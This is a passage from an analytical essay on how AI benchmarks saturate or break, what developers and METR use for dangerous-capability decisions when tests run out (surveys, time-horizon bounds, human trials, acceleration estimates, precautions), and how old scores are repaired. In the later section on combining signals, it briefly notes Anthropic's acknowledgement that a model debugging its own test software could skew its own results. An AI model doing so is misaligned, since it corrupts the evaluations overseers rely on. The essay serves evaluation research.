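Maintainers can also replace tasks before models have learned or mastered them, but a score from May may then be barely comparable with one from November. Artificial Analysis released eight versions of its coding index in those seven months. Its terminal test, Terminal-Bench, went through four versions, and the tasks became harder and fell in number from 89 to 66. Its test of questions about code kept the same basic design, but Artificial Analysis changed the scoring from partial credit to pass or fail, changed the AI judge and reworded 127 grading criteria.

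All these changes may have been improvements, but together they left no part of the May index unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to compare scores only within the current set of tests. An index like this can show which agent is best this month, but not how much agents have improved since spring, unless somebody runs the old agents on the current tests.

Some of this loss is avoidable. When Terminal-Bench corrected its graders in November, Artificial Analysis regraded its saved answers with the new graders, so it didn't have to run the agents again. This works only when the tasks stay the same. When the tasks change, maintainers can keep some old ones in each new version and rerun a few older models on the new version. The reruns cost more than regrading, and developers get longer to learn the tasks that stay.

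### Problems that nobody has solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test made from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He wanted problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

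A grader cannot compare an answer with a known solution when none exists, so models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirms that the submission proves the exact conjecture, or its negation, without adding assumptions. This removes nearly all doubt about the grading, as long as the Lean version of a conjecture matches what the mathematicians meant. Bloom checked the 18 statements that he and Adamczewski had translated automatically, and the other 50 came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind.

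Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the test cannot rank those four. Astra's lead is only two problems, but it is unlikely to be luck, since Astra solved them in all ten attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom recorded. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and the whole effort cost over $220,000.

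A score of zero is also hard to interpret. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while proving a standard result it needs that Lean's library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

The test also loses problems as people and models solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Models trained after that may have the solutions in their training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving such problems out and comparing all models on the rest. But for a model whose training data run to the end of October, that would leave 51 problems that nobody had solved by then. Every earlier model, including Astra, would score zero on them, so there would be no useful baseline for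 measuring the new model's progress.

Other groups have tried to do without Lean. FrontierMath: Open Problems, also from Epoch AI, asks for objects that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Epoch removed two problems in July because the checking programs were unreliable, and it estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions by hand, and at least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Referees would have to grade every new system's submissions by hand too.

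FrontierMath Erdős was available in time to succeed Tier 4, has reliable grading, and leaves a lot of room for scores to improve. But it tests whether a model can produce new mathematics and formalise it, whereas Tier 4 tested whether a model could find answers that the problem writers already knew. Four models also tied at zero on FrontierMath Erdős, so their scores can't be used to link the two scales.

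### Epoch AI's case for optimism

Burnham thinks people have become too gloomy about benchmarks. In the Epoch AI podcast, he argues that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task could become a benchmark. Tests are getting more expensive, but AI companies' revenue is growing, and knowing what their models can do is becoming more important. He would publish small tests early and extend them if they prove hard enough. Adamczewski guesses, very tentatively, that AI tools already double the speed of his work on benchmarks.

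Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests where to look for harder tests. The old ones used only text, took experts at most several hours, were easy to grade, and contained tasks that experts could do better than models. Dropping any one of these features leaves a lot of room for harder tests. For example, Epoch AI's staff photographed the labelled parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models got about 40% right. For work that is harder to grade, benchmark builders could use existing human judges. In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

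FrontierMath Erdős supports this argument, since Epoch AI had this much harder maths test ready when Tier 4 became saturated. OpenAI also had a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but it failed because nobody had checked the tasks thoroughly enough. People may pay well for a new test without paying anyone to audit it, and several organisations used SWE-bench Pro for months before OpenAI audited it.

Burnham's small tests would be quick to build, but they are noisy. With 20 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Such a test can show that models are bad at something, but it can't reliably rank two close rivals. Human grading adds a delay, and Burnham admits that evaluators could no longer run a promising new model on such a test straight away. He accepts slower scores in exchange for more realistic tasks. This seems reasonable for following the field over several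 years, but a developer that releases a model every few weeks would often have no current score to report.

Burnham also argues, correctly, that a test models have mastered by launch day still shows how far they have come, but such a test cannot replace a saturated one. Adamczewski is more cautious about what mastery shows. In 2020, he would have expected models that could answer GPQA's questions to affect the economy far more than they did. He thinks long, complicated work may be inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark. If so, even well-checked successors will keep measuring something narrower than their builders intended.

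## What is used when no valid test is left

When a benchmark fails and has no working successor, most of its users lose a ranking and can wait for a better test. But developers who used it to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability still have to decide whether to release the model. They have relied instead on rough bounds, their own staff's opinions, signs of the feared effect in everyday work, and precautions that assume the model has the ability.

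### What a rule-out test loses when models pass it

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. Suppose that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. They give it a good test, which a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time and a model without it fails 90% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is dangerous:

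$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.006$$

The evaluators' estimate drops from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose models have improved so much that 99% of dangerous ones and 90% of harmless ones pass the test. A pass raises the estimate from 10% to about 11%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing. The table adds a few other cases, all with invented numbers and the same 10% starting point.

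| Test and result | Chance of this result if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, model fails | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Good test, model passes | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| Easy test, model passes | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| Easy test, model fails | 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Test with a faulty grader, model fails | 40% | 90% | 4.7% |

A failure on the easy test would still be reassuring, but about 91% of models pass it. The last row shows how faulty items weaken a rule-out test. If the grader rejects so much correct work that a dangerous model fails 40% of the time, the risk remaining after a failure is nearly eight times as high as with a sound grader.

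Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, a model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. One of the tests was a set of scaled-down research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that ability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, according to its system card, and the previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604.

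Another task was to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental harness and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests of autonomy were saturated and that it would probably stop using them.

Opus 4.6 still failed two of the tasks. It passed 65.8% of the harder checks on a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, below the 90% Anthropic required, and it fell short of the human baseline on the hard version of a forecasting problem. By the logic of the calculation above, those failures are still evidence, and Anthropic could have kept the two tasks and dropped the rest. But two tasks would have provided little evidence for a decision about a whole job.

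The system card also shows how a few faulty tasks could change the result of a rule-out test. For a lower threshold, Anthropic tested whether the model could solve more than half of 45 harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just under the required 22.5. If only three of the 45 tasks were impossible, the model solved more than half of the other 42. About seven would be faulty at the rate OpenAI reported later that month for the whole benchmark, though Anthropic had selected tasks that it considered valid. Anthropic had already met the safety requirements for this threshold, so the result had no practical effect, but a developer that had not met them could have cleared a model because of three faulty tasks.

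### Bounds in place of measurements

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how much work a model can do on its own. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance $P(t)$ that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

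The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

To find $h$, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

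Suppose a model completes 80% of the eight-hour tasks, and the set contains nothing much longer. The curve then gives $h = 8 \times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 20 hours if $\beta$ is 1.5, 32 if it is 1, and 51 if it is 0.75. METR can estimate $\beta$ from the shorter tasks, but that estimate holds beyond eight hours only if success keeps falling off in the same way. METR (2026) warned in March that, as the tasks ran out, its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices like this.

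The curve may not stay regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Models therefore moved from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than they could move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another flat stretch beyond the longest tasks, which models would cross quickly.

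In May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview because it considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. A lower bound like this can show that a model has an ability, but ruling one out requires an upper bound, which METR couldn't supply. The result therefore didn't show whether Mythos Preview could work alone for a week, for anyone worried about models that can. In June, METR obtained three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. A cautious evaluator would have to use the highest, while a developer eager to release could point to the lowest.

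On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks. The post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays figures from the news site The Information that put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

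At that rate, time horizons more than triple in six months, which is about how long METR went between the bound for Mythos Preview and the new results. Models therefore improved a lot before METR could measure them reliably again. The next gap in measurement may be harder to close, because each doubling requires tasks that take people twice as long.

The new set also has open-ended tasks on which models still do badly. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures provide some rule-out evidence because the tasks resemble the part of research that people still do best, but they depend on METR staff's judgement of what counts as useful.

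### How far a working week of benchmark tasks goes

A model with a time horizon of a week on METR's tasks can't necessarily do a week of ordinary research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's own records of its agents' work for its researchers. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably below three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

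In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He says this is because benchmark builders need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and most real work is messier. He also finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

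OpenAI's records have their own selection problem, since researchers decide which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed their choices as the models improved. If they now assign harder work, the success rates understate the progress. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models for users.

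Naam makes a good case against using time horizons to forecast when AI will replace researchers. But the longer figure is still safer for ruling out a danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model can stick to tidy tasks and check the results.

### Asking the people who use the model

With most of its automated tests saturated, Anthropic based its AI R&D-4 decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better harnesses and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace one.

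Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic summarised the survey as 0 out of 16 in favour. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

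When Anthropic repeated the argument in a risk report, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR's most damaging objection concerns the survey's lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have chosen it, and the survey would have unanimously favoured release. Yet evaluators who started from the 10% in the earlier example would have had good reason to become more worried. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

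The follow-ups are also a problem, even if nobody was under pressure. Some people will misread a question like this whatever they think of the model. Because Anthropic went back only to those who gave worrying answers, it could correct only mistakes in that direction. METR considered this a minor issue. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

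One of the five had also never directly answered the question again, so 0 out of 16 was inaccurate. METR suggested saying instead that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for the decision, and the table with the key question described the abilities as ones "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, because its own trials with software developers had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

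The evidence that persuaded METR came mostly from outside the report. METR had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had by then been publicly available for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had made a similar point in March about Anthropic's separate sabotage report, which it would have accepted with less confidence if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

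Using that evidence is sensible, but it exists only because Anthropic had already released the model. Developers therefore cannot use it to decide whether to release a model, and it does not exist for models kept inside the company. METR's review was also slow. Anthropic released the model in early February, and METR formally began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Mythos Preview existed, and the review did not apply to it.

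### Trials with people

Anthropic's automated biology tests were also largely saturated, but it had better evidence than opinions from a trial in which experts with doctorates used the model to help write a detailed protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. The group that used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and Anthropic would have been concerned only if the average had been below 1.8.

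A trial like this is harder to saturate than a quiz because it measures whether people produce a plan that would work. It is also harder to repeat under the same conditions. The group with Opus 4.6 had three days, the group with Opus 4.5 had four, and an earlier group with Opus 4 had two. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 groups averaged 5.6 and 8.4 failures, respectively, and nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the models rather than the time allowed.

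After consulting experts about what a real attempt would require, Anthropic had also lowered the threshold for an important warning from an average of 4.5 failures in previous rounds to 1.8. The result of 6.6 was above both thresholds, so it raised no warning under either. But Anthropic made the change when Opus 4.5 had scored within about one failure of the old threshold, and the new one gave later models much more room. There may have been good scientific reasons for the change, but such a change would raise less suspicion coming from an outside body than from the company whose product is being tested.

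### Watching for the effect itself

The danger behind AI R&D-4 is that AI might speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with the risks. Anthropic already had a higher threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and later in 2026 it was asking whether there had been a sustained twofold acceleration. This question is about the overall pace of progress, so the answer doesn't depend on which individual tests AI passes.

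In August, Anthropic described the speedup in its public risk report as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

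Later estimates appeared in system cards. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites two of them and METR's result of 5 November. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The estimates don't all measure the same quantity, so their order in the table is only a rough guide to the trend.

| Where the estimate appeared | Speedup |
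|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Below 2 |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, possibly more |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 |

METR had far more resources than most outside reviewers get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

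Even with this much access, METR could not determine whether the factor was above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded. It found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

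The index also combines benchmark scores, so a developer that switches to measuring the speed of progress because its tests are saturated still needs unsaturated tests.

The criterion is also slow to detect a change, and better data would not fix this. Suppose that progress suddenly doubles in speed and evaluators measure growth over the past twelve months. The measured speedup is 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six, and 2 only after a full year. A shorter window would react faster but contain fewer models, making the estimate noisier. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained adds to the delay. METR's 1.9 is itself an average over about a year, so if progress was still speeding up, the rate in October was higher.

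Publication adds delay. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's review of it came out just over 16 weeks after that date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed a warning line, Anthropic had at least two newer models.

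Faster progress can also have causes other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff reports don't help much in separating AI's effect from those other factors. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while progress had only about doubled. Both figures could be right if the model speeds up only some of the work. People may also overestimate how much it helps them, as METR suspected of the 16 respondents in February.

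Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

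His argument has some merit, because publishing the causes of a dangerous acceleration could well spread it. But the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to disclose more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR also used its access to say, inconveniently for Anthropic, that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this to be published while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

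Watching for the effect makes sense for research speed because the effect builds up over months and people have time to react. It would be reckless for biological weapons because the first observed effect could be an attack.

### Acting as if the model were dangerous

When evaluators can't rule out a danger, they can take the precautions it would call for. Anthropic did this openly because it lacked tests. After Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model and to hold those reports to the standard that AI R&D-4 requires. It said it wanted to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments to comply with its policy. It therefore prepared a report for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold.

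OpenAI's cybersecurity designations look similar, but the reason for them is less clear. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, a first for any of its launches. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level.

A lack of usable tests is a plausible reason for the first designation. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber tests and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. Anthropic was using "saturated" loosely, since the model solved nearly everything on Cybench within 30 attempts but only 66% of CyberGym on the first attempt. Anthropic's report also does not prove that OpenAI had exhausted its own tests. A developer would write "cannot rule out" if its tests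 were exhausted or if a good test had returned a worrying result.

The second explanation fits Astra better. In four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level to declaring that the model had reached it, which suggests that it found evidence of the ability. If it had only lacked tests, it would more likely have remained uncertain.

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on the probability that the model is dangerous. Let $p$ be that probability, $L$ the loss from releasing a dangerous model without the precaution, and $C$ the cost of applying the precaution to a harmless one. If the precaution prevents the loss, it pays off when

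$$pL > (1-p)\,C$$

After a failure on the good test in the first example, $p$ is 0.6%, and the loss has to be at least 162 times the cost to justify precautions. After a pass on the easy test, $p$ is 11%, and the loss only has to be about 8 times the cost. A developer without a working test should therefore take precautions against much smaller dangers than one with a good test.

Developers will also restrict models more often, because the good test would have cleared 90% of harmless models, and without it every harmless model gets the same restrictions as a dangerous one. The public version of Astra, for example, refuses advanced cyber requests, including some from people who want to defend their own systems. If many such restrictions prove unnecessary, developers will have a growing incentive to stop applying them, and they still won't know which models needed them.

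### Choosing among the substitutes

| Substitute | Speed | Independence | Likely bias | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Fast while the tasks last, then months of delay | High for public models | Overstates ability at messy work; a lower bound can understate the best models | Readers mistake a bound for an estimate |
| Staff survey | Available before release | Low | Towards "safe", because of wording and follow-ups | A dangerous model goes out |
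| Trial with people | Days of expert work, plus recruitment | Medium, if outsiders design and grade it | Depends on the time and skill of the participants | Can go either way |
| Speed of progress | Months after the model is in use | Medium, with the developer's permission | Lags behind a rising rate | The danger is already present |
| Precaution | Immediate | Low, since the developer chooses | Towards "dangerous" | Users lose useful abilities |

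Surveys and precautions are the only options that are always available on the day of release, and they are biased in opposite directions, which is a reason to use them together. Precautions could start automatically, with no follow-up conversations first, if a fifth or more of the staff surveyed see a danger. Opus 4.6 would have met that condition, with five dissenters out of 16, and Anthropic did prepare the extra report.

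Evaluators who combine several weak signals need to check that the signals are independent. Two pieces of evidence that each make danger three times less likely relative to safety lower a 10% risk to 1.2% if they are independent, but only to 3.6% if the second repeats the first. Much of the evidence in the cases above comes from the same few hundred people, who use the model, answer the surveys, choose its tasks and report their own productivity. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own results. Anthropic's review relied so heavily on METR's tests and the months of public use because they were among the few signals that did not pass through its staff.

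## What happens to the old results

Scores from a retired benchmark remain in system cards, charts and forecasts. Readers have to decide which of them to keep believing, based on how the benchmark failed and what people used each score to show.

### Which old scores still hold

Saturation does the least damage to old results. If today's best models all score 98% on a test, nobody can use it to rank them, but a model that scored 60% three years ago still did better than one that scored 45%. Epoch AI relies on this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, still including MMLU, SuperGLUE and the school-maths test GSM8K. These three can't rank the current leaders, but they help to place the weaker models of 2023, many of which would score close to zero on the hardest new tests.

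Overly strict graders make scores too low. If no model can pass the faulty tasks, dividing the score by the share of sound tasks corrects this. OpenAI listed 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as faulty, so GPT-4o's score of 33.2% becomes 39.7%. This overcorrects when models pass some of the faulty tasks, as Anthropic's newest models must have if OpenAI's list is right.

Contamination inflates scores, and usually nobody knows when the inflation began. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so even the first models tested may have been trained on some of them. Developers also choose and filter their training data differently, so some models probably gained more than others. OpenAI's probing did not measure how many points each model gained from contamination.

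Strict graders and contamination do more harm together than separately. In a hypothetical example, model A solves 60% of the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified and model B solves 55%. If neither passes any of the 82 faulty tasks, A scores 50.2% and B scores 46.0%, so A still leads. If B has memorized the fixes for half of the faulty tasks, it scores 54.2% and overtakes A.

| Old claim | After saturation | After strict grading | After contamination |
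|---|---|---|---|
| One model beat another | Holds for scores below the ceiling | Usually holds if all models fail the faulty tasks | Unsafe, especially between developers |
| Models improved at a certain rate | Holds until the scores bunch at the top | Progress looks too slow, most of all near the ceiling | Progress may look too fast from an unknown date |
| A model lacked a dangerous ability | Holds for models that failed | Weaker, because the model may have been better than its score | Holds, because the model failed even with some answers in its training data |

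For the tests in the last row, a strict grader can make a dangerous model look weak, but leaked answers can't; they can only cause a false alarm about a harmless one. Developers who used such a test should first recheck the decisions where the score was closest to the limit, starting with models that people still use, and run those models on current tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored just under the limit on Anthropic's 45 hard SWE-bench tasks. If a model solved 5% of the tasks and the limit was 50%, no plausible number of faulty tasks would change the decision.

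### Repairing FrontierMath

When the questions are wrong but the answers haven't leaked, the maintainers can repair the test and score the models again. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, it posted a warning on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them.

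The corrected version came out a month later, on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The repair affected 147 problems, or 42% of the benchmark, more than expected from the May warning. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers, perhaps because a broken research-level problem is harder to fix.

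Epoch AI announced that scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, as reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. One would expect this if nearly every model failed the faulty problems. The problems are mostly unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a wrong answer from the key. But the result doesn't apply to every faulty test. In an account of its researchers' work on benchmark errors, Stanford University (2025) warned that flawed tests can promote weak models and penalise better ones.

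Even for FrontierMath, rescoring provides only limited reassurance. Epoch AI at first rescored only a selection of notable models, so the comparison provides little information about the rest. One problem in the new Tier 4 is worth 2.3 points, and models with close scores could swap places while the rankings remain "broadly similar". OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its models' positions need more caution than the others', however accurate the answer key is.

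A similar repair would have done less for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI could make a FrontierMath problem usable again by correcting its wrong answer. Rewriting the `get_annotation` test to accept any function name would make that task fair, but a model that has memorized the official fix would still pass it.

### Changes in the harness and the calculation

Old scores can also go out of date even when the tasks don't change. On 12 February 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for that benchmark, the test environments, and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it reran the key models, their scores rose significantly.

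A chart that mixed the two sets of runs would make improvements from the harness look like improvements in the newer models. Epoch AI avoids this on its SWE-bench Verified page by numbering the new setup 2.0.0 and leaving older runs out of the default graph. By 6 March it had made three smaller updates, numbered 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, and it expected none of them to change existing scores. Readers can therefore tell from the first digit whether two results are comparable.

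Switching harnesses can change SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's research. Developers have also run different numbers of tasks, which affects scores much less. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could change any model's score by at most 3.2 points.

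A weak harness is a particular problem for old safety decisions because, like a strict grader, it can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model failed a rule-out test in 2024, the failure may be partly due to the tools it had. Anyone who still has access to the model can check by running it again with a modern harness.

METR had to revise old results because of a mistake in how it fitted the curves behind its time horizons. Until 3 March 2026, its software didn't simply look for the curve that fitted best. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software maximised

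$$10\,L - \beta^2$$

where $L$ measures how well the curve fits and $\beta$ is its slope. The second term penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves came out slightly too shallow.

A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, and its success curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. A penalty used in fitting the curves made them shallower, so a strong model's curve reached 50% at a longer task length, which made its time horizon too long. Weak models' time horizons tended to be too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. To make the correction, METR only had to refit the curves to the results it already had.

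Because the error was larger for recent models, it also made progress look too fast. Suppose that time horizons appeared to grow eightfold in a year, doubling every four months. If the error made the last value 20% too high but didn't affect the first, dividing the last value by 1.2 reduces the growth to 6.7 times and lengthens the doubling time to about 4.4 months. (If METR instead had to cut the last value by 20%, the growth is 6.4 times and the doubling time is about 4.5 months.) Time horizons still grow quickly after either correction, but a forecast that extends the trend for several years would change noticeably.

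The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often reach a factor of two in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks that Opus 4.6 did especially well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

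When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had, if anything, improved. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried also lowered the recent values, so the choice of curve is more likely to have made the last part of the published trend too high than too low.

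The human times behind the curve are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) discloses that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent time horizons fell by another 10% to 15%.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Repair and refitting keep one test's history usable. To continue a trend after the test has ended, researchers have to link its scores to those of other tests, using models evaluated on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI used the same method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

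They give every model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all 1,324 scores in the data.

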